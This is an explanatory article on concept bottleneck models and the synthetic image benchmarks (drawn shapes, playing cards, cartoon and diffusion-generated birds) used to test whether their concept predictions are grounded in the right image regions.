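# Controlled synthetic-image benchmarks for testing the robustness of concept bottleneck models

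## What is a concept bottleneck model, and why are ordinary photographs a weak test of its concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that classifies an input in two steps. It first predicts a list of human-readable attributes, called concepts, and then predicts the class from that list alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it might predict whether each of a hundred or more attributes is present, such as a blue crown or a spotted breast, and then predict the species from those answers. A person can compare the list with the photograph and correct it, which nobody can do with the unnamed numbers inside an ordinary image classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its name and present form. Earlier systems for recognising faces and animals had worked the same way, but they fell behind networks that predict the label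 directly from pixels.

The list of concepts is useful only if a prediction such as "blue crown: present" is *grounded*, meaning that it depends on the crown in the picture. A prediction that depends on the species, the background or another part of the bird is ungrounded, even if it is correct. Photographs are a weak test of grounding because crown colour and species nearly always go together in nature. Controlled synthetic benchmarks are meant to avoid this problem by using generated images in which classes and attributes vary separately, so that a species known for its blue crown can appear with a yellow one.

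### The two parts and how to train them

The *concept detector*, g, turns an image x into predicted concepts, and the *label predictor*, h, predicts a class using only those predictions, so the full model computes h(g(x)). For a photograph of a Blue Jay, g might output 0.97 for "blue crown", 0.02 for "yellow crown" and 0.05 for "spotted breast". In the bird models, h is usually a single layer of weights. For each species, it multiplies every concept output by a weight and adds up the results, and the model predicts the species with the highest total.

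Koh and colleagues start with an ordinary image network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a penalty that pushes each unit towards its concept's label. Training images therefore need both concept and class labels, while new images need neither. The part of the model that predicts concepts and the part that predicts the class from them can be trained in three ways.

*Independent* training fits g on images and their true concepts, fits h on true concepts and classes, and joins the two only afterwards. At test time h then receives g's imperfect output, which it never met in training. *Sequential* training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and fits h on what g actually outputs. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

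loss = (class error) + λ × (sum of concept errors),

where λ sets how much the concept errors count. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier, with nothing holding its middle units to their names. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

On a standard set of bird photographs, Koh and colleagues obtained these results:

| Training | Species correct | Concepts correct |
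|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network without concept training | 82.5% | 90.7% (read out afterwards by a linear classifier) |

*Task accuracy* is the share of species predicted correctly, and *concept accuracy* is the share of concepts predicted correctly. The bottleneck lowers task accuracy somewhat here, but joint training recovers most of the loss by letting the class labels reshape the concept outputs. Because of the labels, the concept accuracies near 97% are much weaker evidence that the detectors work than they appear to be.

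### Interventions, and what else a concept output can carry

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with its correct value and recomputes the class. Koh and colleagues tried this on models that grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The gain depends on how the model was trained. With every concept corrected, the independently trained model did best, since its h had been trained on true concept values. A joint model with too small a λ got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected, because its h had learned to treat the concept outputs as something other than the concepts they were named after.

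A *hard* CBM rounds each concept prediction to 0 or 1 before passing it on, whereas a *soft* CBM passes on the probability or raw score. Soft outputs are easier to train and usually give better task accuracy, but they also allow *leakage*, where the concept outputs carry information about the class beyond what the concepts themselves mean.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a detector for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then froze the detector and trained a label predictor on its outputs to classify each digit as odd or even. Both concepts are false for every image in the set, so a predictor that used only their meaning could do no better than chance, but the trained predictor reached 69% accuracy. The soft score for "is a 4" depends on how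 far an image lies from that concept's boundary, so different digits get different low scores, and the label predictor learned to use these differences. The detector was trained without the odd-or-even labels, so joint training can't be the only cause of the problem. Hard concepts don't fully solve it either, because a modest number of them, even meaningless ones, can together carry a good deal of information about the image.

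Formal definitions of leakage usually use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Under the definition in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), a concept leaks class information when I(predicted concept; class) exceeds I(true concept; class). *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much information the soft outputs add about the class once the hard values are known.

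Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model confined to the remaining concepts may be unable to recognise a reptile. Forbidding leakage would then keep the concepts pure but leave a model nobody would use. On this view, leakage is benign as long as the model stays accurate and corrections still help. That seems right about usefulness, but it leaves open whether any single concept output reflects the attribute it names.

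One popular variant, the concept embedding model (CEM), adds this extra room deliberately. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced it. For each concept, a CEM computes two vectors from the image, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". It also predicts a probability p that the concept is present, and passes the mixture p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻ to the label predictor. Suppose p is 0.1, but a person knows that the concept is present. The person can intervene by setting p to 1, so that the label predictor receives v⁺ instead of a mixture that is nine-tenths v⁻. Random interventions during training prepare the model for such corrections.

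A concept's vector holds far more information than whether the concept is present, but a user sees only the probability p. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on bird photographs. A CEM classified species with 76.9% accuracy, but a linear classifier using only the CEM's concept probabilities reached 69.7%. Much of the class information missing from the probabilities was in the vectors.

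### The birds and their shared lists

Most of these experiments use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The labels are noisy because each photograph was described by a single crowdworker with no particular expertise in birds. One worker might tick a red belly where another would tick a rufous (reddish-brown) one for the same species.

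Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", all of them get that label. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Most later work has kept this version. The vote turns *image-level* labels, one list per photograph, into *class-level* labels, one list per species. A male and a female of the same species therefore get the same labels even where their plumage differs, and a bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch is still labelled with a leg colour.

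When every image in a class gets the same concept labels, a model can predict them without looking at any concept. It could recognise the species from its overall appearance and output that species' list of concepts. Saralajew and colleagues point out that whenever such a model gets the species right, its concept accuracy on that photograph is 100%, whatever the photograph shows. Getting the species wrong lowers its concept accuracy only a little, because the species that a model confuses tend to look alike and so have similar lists.

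A hypothetical case shows how little. Suppose a model identifies 75% of photographs correctly, and that when it errs, the wrong species shares 80% of its concepts with the right one. Its concept accuracy from pure copying is

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95.

So a model can reach 95% concept accuracy without having concept detectors in any meaningful sense. The independent model of Koh and colleagues had 76.0% task accuracy and 96.6% concept accuracy. The same calculation, run backwards from these figures, shows that copying alone would produce them if confused species shared about 86% of their concepts. That much overlap is easy to reach, because most entries in any species' list are "absent", so even unrelated birds agree on many of them.

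None of this proves that the model copied. Koh and colleagues noted in a footnote that a model relying on spurious cues could score well on concepts if the validation set was skewed. Saralajew and colleagues go further and argue that near-perfect scores are themselves suspicious. Class-level and image-level labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, so a detector that reported what each photograph shows should disagree with the species list fairly often. Some of the disagreement between the labels comes from annotators' errors, which a good detector would not reproduce, so the argument is suggestive but not conclusive.

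They also trained classifiers on only the true image-level concepts, and the best one identified 37.5% of species, about half of what CBMs achieve. They treat this number as a reference point, not a ceiling, because the annotations are noisy and a detector may pick up real gradations that a yes-or-no label misses. Still, a large part of the usual task accuracy must come from something the concept labels don't record.

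They also built a CBM that scores each concept from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so each score can be traced to a place in the image. When the model was trained on class-level labels, the patch that determined the score was near the correct part of the bird 80% of the time for head concepts, 18% for body concepts and 1% for tail concepts. The model was mostly predicting body, wing and tail attributes from the head, which is a good indicator of species. With image-level labels, the figure for body concepts rose to 46%, so the shortcut is at least partly due to the labels.

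Going back to image-level labels and cleaning them up would help, but it would not show whether a model bases its answer on the relevant body part. Even with a perfect label on every photograph, nearly every Blue Jay in the test set would have a blue crown, so a model that looked at the crown and a model that inferred its color from the species would give the same answer. Covering part of the photograph helps to distinguish them. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a CEM's concept referred to, the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, and blurring a random patch produced about half of that drop. Such a test can show that a detector ignores the crown, but not whether it would report yellow if the crown were yellow.

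As long as the test birds belong to the training species, nobody can distinguish a model that detects concepts from one that has memorised a list of concepts for each species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of generated birds, makes this its central criticism of the original evaluation. The two kinds of model give different answers on a *new combination*, a known class paired with a known concept that never accompanied it in training, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown.

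### Why the field kept using such data

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found CUB in 72 of them. The next most common datasets were AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, in 22 papers, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, in 21.

They checked the ten most used datasets for four faults:

- noisy annotations, where the labels contain errors or the annotators were unsure;
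- missing annotations, such as an attribute that CUB records as "not visible";
- subjective concepts, on which reasonable people differ;
- no well-defined use, meaning that correcting a concept has no clear practical stake.

CUB has all four faults. Subjective concepts are the most common, affecting eight of the ten datasets. Besides affecting scores, the faults make it hard to tell whether a poor result on CUB comes from the model or the labelling.

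Better data would be expensive because concept labels take one judgement per concept for every image, while a class label takes only one judgement per image. A task with m concepts therefore costs about m times as much to annotate. CUB has 11,788 species labels but roughly 3.7 million attribute labels (11,788 × 312), and having a second person check each attribute would double the larger number. Expert labelling is limited by the same expense. In the knee X-ray collection, two radiologists read the overall arthritis grade and a third settled important disagreements, but most of the concepts had a single reader. A program that draws each image from a chosen list of attributes avoids this expense because the list already provides the labels.

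Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), who introduced the *CBM-Bench* suite of metrics, found that researchers still judge CBMs mostly by concept accuracy and task accuracy, although several groups had already shown that both can be high while grounding is poor.

### Four things called robustness

Papers on these models often describe them as "robust" or not, but the word covers at least four properties. For instance, Skirzyński and colleagues cite work on noisy labels, planted attacks and whether a concept prediction depends on the right region of the image, all as work on robustness. A result about one property may be irrelevant to another.

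Bader and colleagues study whether a detector can recognize concepts in new combinations. For example, they ask whether a detector trained on images of Blue Jays and, separately, on images of yellow crowns reports the yellow crown when the two appear together.

A class prediction is stable if it stays the same when the image changes in a way that should not affect the class. Koh and colleagues tested a version of this by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto unfamiliar backgrounds. Stability is distinct from grounding and can conflict with it. A model that outputs the standard list of Blue Jay concepts for every Blue Jay, even one with a yellow crown, has a perfectly stable class prediction but an ungrounded concept. If the model instead reports the yellow crown correctly, it gives its label predictor a list that matches no species from training, and the predicted species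 may well change.

Resistance to deliberate attack is robustness to changes chosen by an adversary. In a backdoor attack, for example, someone plants altered examples in the training data so that a particular trigger later produces the wrong output. Good behaviour under ordinary variation is weak evidence of this resistance, because an attacker can look for the most damaging change.

Finally, some researchers ask whether interventions still help when the data are flawed, such as when an important concept is missing from the list or another model supplied the concept labels. This depends on the label predictor as much as on the detector. Corrections can greatly improve a model with poor detectors if its label predictor, h, learned from true concept values. Correcting a concept that isn't on the model's list doesn't help, however good its detectors are.

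## How do image sets separate classes from concepts, and what did the first drawn ones show?

The designer of a controlled image set fixes, for every class and concept, the share of that class's images in which the concept is present, written P(concept | class). In a set of generated bird images, for example, the designer can choose how often each crown colour appears with each species rather than accept the frequencies found in nature. The designer also knows every label by construction.

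With CUB's class-level labels, each of these shares is 0 or 1. A designer can set a share to 0.5 in every class, so that knowing the species doesn't help predict the crown. The designer can also set it to 0 in training and 1 in the test, so that a guess based on the species is always wrong.

### Two species and two crown colours

Blue Jays, for example, have blue crowns, and Yellow-headed Blackbirds have yellow ones. Two species and two crown colours make four combinations, but the training images include only two of them.

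| | Blue crown | Yellow crown |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Jay | in training | never in training |
| Yellow-headed Blackbird | never in training | in training |

A detector for the concept "yellow crown" could work in two ways. A true detector responds only to the colour of the crown. A *class-copier* identifies the species from the wings and tail, then outputs the crown colour that species had in training. Both are always right on ordinary test images, however many there are, because those images come from the same two cells as the training images. On a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, the true detector outputs "present" and the class-copier outputs "absent". Over the two unseen cells, the true detector scores 100% and the class-copier 0%.

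Real networks can fall anywhere in between, since a detector may use both the crown and the rest of the bird. A low score on the unseen cells is also partly due to the training data. "Yellow crown" and "Yellow-headed Blackbird" were true of exactly the same training images, so the data did not determine whether the label referred to the crown or the species.

A designer can supply that reason by letting a share q of the training images come from the two empty cells. If both species and both colours are equally common, the correlation between species and colour is the share of images that fit the usual pairing minus the share that break it:

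correlation = (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q.

The correlation is 1 with no exceptions, 0.9 if one image in twenty is an exception, and 0 if half are. An experiment can measure how many exceptions a network needs before it learns the crown.

### How many cells there are

The usual version of CUB has 200 species and 112 concepts, which makes 22,400 species-concept pairs. Each pair has two cells, concept present and concept absent, and class-level labels fill only one, leaving 22,400 cells empty. Putting 20 test images in each empty cell would take 448,000 images, many showing birds that don't exist.

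These cells cover only one concept at a time. The number of complete concept lists doubles with every concept added, so ten yes-or-no concepts allow 1,024 lists, and 112 allow about 5 × 10³³. No dataset covers that many, so designers either use few concepts or sample the combinations they care about. Generating the images makes this sampling practical because, once the program exists, each additional labelled image takes only a little computing time.

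### Four ways to make the images

| Method | Control | Realism | Main cost | Does the tested model need retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn or rendered scenes | Exact | Low | Writing the program | Yes |
| Edits inside a generator | Partial, since one change may bring others with it | Fairly high | A trained generator, and finding the right edit | Not if the generator makes the kind of image the model knows |
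| Diffusion images made from prompts | Likely but not guaranteed | High | Computing time, and checking the results | No, if the concepts are the same |
| Edited photographs | Good for removing a part, harder for replacing one | Highest, apart from traces of the edit | Manual work on each image | No |

A drawing program places every attribute itself, so its labels are right unless the program has a bug. The robot and Sudoku images of Skirzyński and colleagues were drawn this way. An image generator is a network that turns a set of numbers into a picture. Changing some of those numbers can change one feature, such as the picture's colouring, but may also affect features that the designer wanted to keep. A diffusion model makes images from a written description, but the images may not match it, so SUB, whose birds come from such a model, depends on checks of the finished images.

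Photographs start out realistic, but editing them is slow. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, erased the bill from a CUB photograph, and their concept detector still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of these concepts, erasing the whole head made little difference. When they edited photographs of traffic signs, removing the "1" barely changed the output for either "number 1" or "number 2", while removing the "2" changed both. They judged hand editing suitable only for a first look and turned to generated scenes to measure the effect over a whole test set.

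### A generator without pictures

The simplest early example of this sort of control has no images. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) studied why interventions help much more on some datasets than on others. When they corrected every concept, the class error fell to 0% on CUB but stayed around 29% on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs. The two datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison alone to explain the gap, so the researchers wrote a generator with a separate setting for each suspected cause.

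It works as follows. There are 100 classes and 100 concepts, and each class gets a yes-or-no list c. On average 80% of the entries are "absent", about the same *sparsity* as in CUB. Classes come in small groups that share a template, and each class flips one entry of the template, so two classes in a group differ in exactly two concepts. The input for an example is

x = Wc + z,

where W is a fixed table of random numbers that scrambles the list and z is random noise. To imitate an incomplete concept list, the experimenter deletes some concepts from the model's list after generating the data. To imitate diversity within a class, the experimenter flips each concept value with a small probability d.

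Shin and colleagues then corrected concepts one at a time, starting with those the model was least certain about. Halving the class error took two corrections with moderate noise and 17 with heavy noise. When half the concepts were hidden, the error was still about 13% after all available corrections, but it fell to zero when the list was complete. More diversity within classes raised the error before and after correction. A different method, which starts with the concepts that contribute most to the class scores, worked less well as sparsity (the share of absent concepts) fell from 80% towards 50%, probably because many concepts then contribute about equally.

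Hidden concepts and diverse classes are therefore plausible reasons for the remaining error on SkinCon. Class diversity also matters on CUB, but the majority vote hides it. When Shin and colleagues skipped the vote, correcting CUB concepts in random order did not reduce the class error.

The generator can't test grounding in the sense of the crown example. Its inputs are lists of numbers with no parts or background, so there is no right or wrong place for a detector to take its evidence from.

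### When two concepts keep appearing together

For their main experiments, Heidemann and colleagues rendered scenes with the program behind CLEVR, a well-known set of images of simple 3D objects. The six concepts were shapes: cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). Each full training set had 10,000 images, each with two to four shapes of random size, colour and material. They trained only concept detectors, so the experiment has no classes. Instead, one shape plays the role of the species in the crown example, because it can be used to guess another shape.

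They varied the correlation between torus and icosphere from 0 to 1 and tested every detector on images where the two were uncorrelated. Accuracy on the torus did not fall at any correlation, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation passed about 0.9. If each shape appears in half the images, the formula above gives about 500 exceptions among 10,000 images at a correlation of 0.9. With only a fifth to a half of the training data, accuracy on the icosphere dropped at lower correlations. The number of exceptions therefore seems to matter as well as their share, and a shape that is harder to learn probably needs more of them.

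An ordinary test would have missed the problem. Heidemann and colleagues took a detector trained on half the data at a correlation of 0.89. It looked fine on test images with the same correlation as its training images. Three other measurements revealed the weak icosphere detector:

- its accuracy was lower on images with only one of the two shapes;
- the pixels that influenced the output most often lay outside the icosphere;
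- when they rendered a scene again without the icosphere, the output often failed to change to "absent".

They then made each of the 15 possible pairs of shapes perfectly correlated in turn. Some of the results, again on uncorrelated test images, were:

| Pair that always appeared together | Accuracy on each shape |
|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | torus 99.5%, icosphere 43.1% |
| Torus and sphere | torus 99.3%, sphere 43.3% |
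| Cone and cube | cone 99.8%, cube 45.1% |
| Cube and sphere | cube 66.1%, sphere 78.4% |
| Sphere and icosphere | sphere 72.5%, icosphere 72.0% |

The scores near 44% suggest that the network detected one shape entirely in place of the other. If each image holds two, three or four different shapes with equal probability, any two shapes are both present or both absent in 44% of images, so an "icosphere" output that actually detected the torus would be right 44% of the time. The torus and cone have distinctive outlines, and in most pairs the network seems to have learned the easier shape and used it for both labels. Where neither shape was much easier, both detectors were mediocre.

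Correlating two shapes could also reduce accuracy on other shapes. When the cube and torus always appeared together, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 77.2%, although the cylinder wasn't correlated with anything. Training a separate network for each shape brought it back to about 98%. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the cube and cylinder share visual features, and that a joint network fails to develop these features when it never properly learns the cube.

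They also gave extra training weight to images containing only one of the two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6%, still well below the accuracy with uncorrelated data. At a correlation of exactly 1, there would be no such images to weight. CUB's class-level labels correlate a species and its concepts in this way, and changing the training procedure can't supply the missing evidence.

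In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), however, interventions improved accuracy more as the correlation between concepts rose, because a model that has learned this relationship can use one corrected concept to help predict others. The experiments used handwritten digits whose colour was related to their value. A dataset with correlated concepts can therefore be useful for demonstrating interventions even if it is bad for training a detector to recognise its concept by appearance.

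### Where the evidence in the image comes from

In 2021, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues traced the concept predictions of CUB models back to the image in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. This suggested that the models were using the wrong parts of the image, but it was unclear whether the CBM design or the bird data was at fault.

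Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with drawn playing cards. Each image shows three cards, each concept is a particular card, and the class is the rank of the hand in Three Card Poker, such as "pair" or "straight flush". They made three versions with 10,000 images each:

- In the *random* version the program draws any three of the 52 cards, so no card predicts another. The classes come out very uneven, with 5,191 training images of "high card" and 20 of "straight flush".
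- The *poker* version balances the classes, so some cards appear together more often than others. Its 1,166 straight flushes in training use only 48 combinations of cards.
- In the *class-level* version each rank is always the same three cards, which leaves 11 concepts. The two and four of hearts, for example, appear only in the straight flush and always together.

Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in all three versions, so it did not distinguish them. Furby and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network and divides a prediction among the pixels that contributed to it. They measured what share of the positive contribution fell on the correct card of the three. In the random and poker versions, the share was mostly between 70% and 80%. For a network trained without concept labels, it was 30% to 40%, about the same as an even split across the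 three cards.

In the class-level version, most concepts scored low. The main exceptions were the four of clubs and the four of spades, each of which appears in two hands with different other cards. This fits the crown example, since the network could learn which pixels belonged to a card only if the other cards in the hand varied.

The same CBM design could thus use the right or wrong part of the image, depending on the training images. This counts against reading the CUB results as proof that CBMs can't be grounded. However, the class-level version differs from the others in more than co-occurrence, since it also has far fewer concepts and distinct hands. The measurement can also mislead, as when the five of clubs scored high partly because the detectors for other cards also used its pixels.

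#### Taking a part away

A more direct test is to remove the part and see whether the output changes. In photographs, researchers usually cover the part with a black or blurred patch, but a bird with a black square for a tail is unlike anything in the training data. The square, rather than the missing tail, might then cause any change in the output.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoided this by rendering cartoon birds whose parts can be removed cleanly. They designed 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings, which give 2,592 possible birds, and picked 50 at random as species. The set has 50,000 training and 500 test images, in which the viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary. A human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly.

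Some of the training images also lack parts, so the network has already been trained on birds without beaks. Such a bird may fit several species, and training then treats every species that has all the remaining parts as equally correct. After this training, a drop in a species' score when the beak is removed is fair evidence that the network was using the beak.

Hesse and colleagues used the set to grade methods for explaining image classifiers, not CBMs. One of the classifiers was ProtoPNet, whose explanations match patches of an image to supposedly similar patches of training images. Of 1,000 patches they examined, only 51% touched the same body part as their match, and 26.3% touched no part of a bird. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) later used a version of FunnyBirds with controlled correlations to test a way of separating correlated concepts inside ordinary networks.

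Removing a concept tests only the case where it is absent. A detector that responds to any beak would pass, even though it couldn't tell a yellow beak from a red one. FunnyBirds could support a stricter test that swaps one version of a part for another, because 2,542 of its possible birds belong to no species and a program could render any of them. But Hesse and colleagues did not build their evaluation around such swaps.

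#### Changing everything else

The opposite approach is to keep the relevant part of the image unchanged and alter the rest. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, drew images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding either a triangle or a square. Every position has two concepts, "is triangle" and "is square". The shape at each position is independent of the others, so a detector for one position can't become more accurate by using the rest of the image.

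Their strictest measure, *locality leakage*, searches for the most damaging change outside the concept's own region:

leakage = average over concepts of the largest possible |new output − old output|,

where the pixels in the concept's region stay fixed and all others may change. Zero means that nothing elsewhere in the image affects the output. One means that changes elsewhere can push it from one extreme to the other. The networks had perfect concept and task accuracy, yet leakage was at least 0.4 for all of them and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training on deliberately altered images all failed to bring it close to zero without hurting accuracy.

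Raman and colleagues found that deeper networks leaked more, even with the same number of parameters, and they recommend smaller models partly for this reason. The pattern disappeared when they switched to fully connected networks, a simpler design, so the advice about depth may not apply widely.

High leakage is also compatible with the good results on playing cards. Furby and colleagues examined which pixels a detector uses on ordinary images, while locality leakage measures what an adversary could do to it, and image networks in general are easy to fool with tailored changes. A milder test by Raman and colleagues supports this reading. Blanking out a shape changed the seven-layer model's output for that shape by 0.500 on average, while blanking out a different shape changed it by only 0.052. On ordinary drawn images, the detectors seem to have taken most of their evidence from the relevant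 shape.

Concept embedding models (CEMs) do much worse on the same comparison. Masking the shape itself moved the output by 0.380, and masking another shape moved it by 0.355. Raman and colleagues still regard CEMs as a promising remedy because their leakage was lower (0.724, against 1.000 for the ordinary CBM). The masking figures are evidence against that view, but they need some caution because their table's caption describes masking on the drawn images as left out.

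For the third measure, Raman and colleagues compared ordinary images that agree on one concept and differ elsewhere, and recorded the largest difference in that concept's output. This time they varied how many of the possible concept combinations appeared in training and found that, as in the other drawn sets, more variety helped. Training on half of the 256 combinations possible with eight positions (2⁸) reduced the difference to 0.06. On both CUB and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, training on half of the available combinations reduced it to 0.14.

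They also give a theorem on why correlated concepts are so easy to fake. Suppose a model predicts certain concepts perfectly, and s of them are good indicators of another concept, such as tail colour. Each indicator occurs in at least a share β of the images and, when it occurs, gives the tail colour correctly with probability at least 1 − α. Then some predictor that uses only the indicators has an error of at most

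α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The first term covers images where an indicator is present but wrong, and the second covers images with no indicator. With ten indicators, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08, so a "tail detector" could be right on 92% of images without using any of the tail's pixels. The second term assumes the indicators are independent, but the colours of a bird's parts are not, so the formula is better as an illustration than as an estimate for CUB.

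CUB models behaved much as the argument suggests. When Raman and colleagues masked the body part that a concept refers to, the output changed by 0.113 on average, and when they masked an unrelated part, it changed by 0.107. The gap was wider on COCO, at 0.144 against 0.095, possibly because objects in everyday scenes vary more freely than the parts of a bird.

### Exchanging detectors between models

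If a concept output represents the concept it is named for, a label predictor should work with any detector trained on the same concepts. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five CBMs independently and connected each model's detector to the label predictor of every other model, which gives 20 exchanged pairs. A large drop in accuracy means that a detector and its own label predictor had learned an encoding of the concepts that the other models don't share.

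The controlled version uses drawings of a single circle, square or triangle in one of three colours and two sizes, on the left or right of the canvas. That makes ten concepts, and the task they report has five classes based on shape and colour. They trained all models jointly and varied λ, the weight on the concept errors:

| λ | Own detector | Exchanged detector | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
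| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Random guessing gives 20% accuracy on five equally common classes and 50% on a yes-or-no concept. At λ = 0.01 the models were therefore almost perfect at the task while their concept outputs were close to meaningless. This is an extreme case of leakage, and the drawn images make it easy to see because the labels are clean and the concepts are simple enough to learn perfectly at λ = 1. Small values of λ are also used on real images. Shin and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for joint training on CUB, following the original CBM experiments, though the same value is a stronger constraint if the code sums the concept errors than if it averages them.

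Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose training each detector with five label predictors at once and hiding a random fifth of the concept outputs from each predictor. This makes a private code less useful because it has to work for all five. At λ = 0.1, this training raised accuracy after an exchange from 26.1% to 48.6%. However, only 62.3% of the concepts were correct, so increasing λ worked far better in this task.

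On CUB, with λ = 1, exchanging detectors lowered accuracy only from 70.7% to 70.2%. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez conclude that concept detection on CUB is mostly reliable, but this result doesn't show that the detectors find the concepts in the image. Two detectors that recognized the species and reported its listed concepts would be just as interchangeable if they were trained on the same lists. CUB's class-level labels make this shortcut available to every model, and the exchange test can't detect it because the test only reveals information encoded in a way that other models can't read.

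The five detectors also sometimes disagree sharply, despite the high average. For one photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird in the cuckoo family, they put the probability of grey legs at 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99.

### The objection that these are toy images

Every experiment on drawn images described here used networks trained on those drawings. A CBM for birds has no output for "icosphere", and testing a hospital's X-ray model on playing cards wouldn't show whether it is grounded. The results therefore apply to training methods and can't show whether a particular model in use is reliable. Drawn images are also easier than photographs because their shapes have sharp edges and plain colours, and the correct answer is never a matter of opinion, as it can be when deciding whether a bird's belly is red or rufous. Success on them may only mean that the task was simple.

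Comparing two versions of a drawn set gives stronger evidence. If the network design and image style stay the same and only the correlation between two shapes changes, the correlation must be what ruined the icosphere detector. The correlation is therefore enough to cause the failure, even without noisy labels or hidden body parts. The comparison doesn't measure how strong the effect will be in photographs, where a network usually starts from features it learned on other images.

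The partial checks against real images mostly show effects in the same direction as the synthetic tests. Heidemann and colleagues found lower accuracy on CUB photographs that showed only one of two strongly correlated concepts. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts in FunnyBirds, saw little change in their measurements and went back to the simpler version. They still recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images.

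Furby and colleagues got a weaker result on chest X-rays. When every image in a class was labeled with the same findings, their models used nearly the same pixels for every finding. With separate labels for each image, the pixels differed between findings, but even then less than 40% of the contribution fell inside the regions that radiologists had outlined. For some findings, such as lung opacity, the class-level models scored better on this measure. The X-ray labels were extracted automatically from written reports and contain errors, so the X-rays differ from the cards in label quality as well as realism.

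Testing a model already trained on photographs requires photorealistic images that combine the concepts it learned in ways absent from its training data. SUB provides such images for models trained on CUB, but its labels are less certain than those of images drawn by a program.

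## How is a realistic bird with one changed attribute generated and checked?

SUB, short for "Substitutions on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB)", contains 38,400 photorealistic pictures. Each is meant to show one of 33 CUB species with one attribute replaced, such as a Cardinal with a spotted breast. Bader and colleagues made the pictures with FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model from Black Forest Labs that starts from random noise. At each step, a network takes the noisy image and a text prompt and predicts which part of the image is noise. The program removes some of the predicted noise and repeats the process until a clean picture remains.

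The simplest approach, describing the bird in a text prompt, can fail to change the attribute. When Bader and colleagues prompted FLUX for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it generated an ordinary Blue Jay with a blue crown.

### Why a prompt is not enough

Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, call this problem *concept association bias*: the generator ties some visual attributes so tightly to a thing that the prompt can't override them. In their notation, A is the thing, b is the requested attribute, and the generator ignores b when

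D( p(image | A, b) ‖ p(image | A) ) ≈ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the example here, this means that "Blue Jay with a yellow crown" and "Blue Jay" produce nearly the same range of pictures. The bias is strongest for things that vary little in appearance. Won and colleagues study extreme cases such as the Earth and the Mona Lisa, of which there is only one, but Blue Jays also look much alike.

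Won and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the generator processes text. The prompt passes through a stack of layers, and each layer receives only the output of the one before, so later layers can't recover information that an earlier one loses. They argue that in "Earth is a purple planet", information about the word "purple" is often present in the early layers but fades by the last one. When they mixed an early layer's output back into the first denoising steps, the unusual attributes appeared more often. They tested this on two versions of Stable Diffusion, not on FLUX, so it may be only part of the explanation for the Blue Jay.

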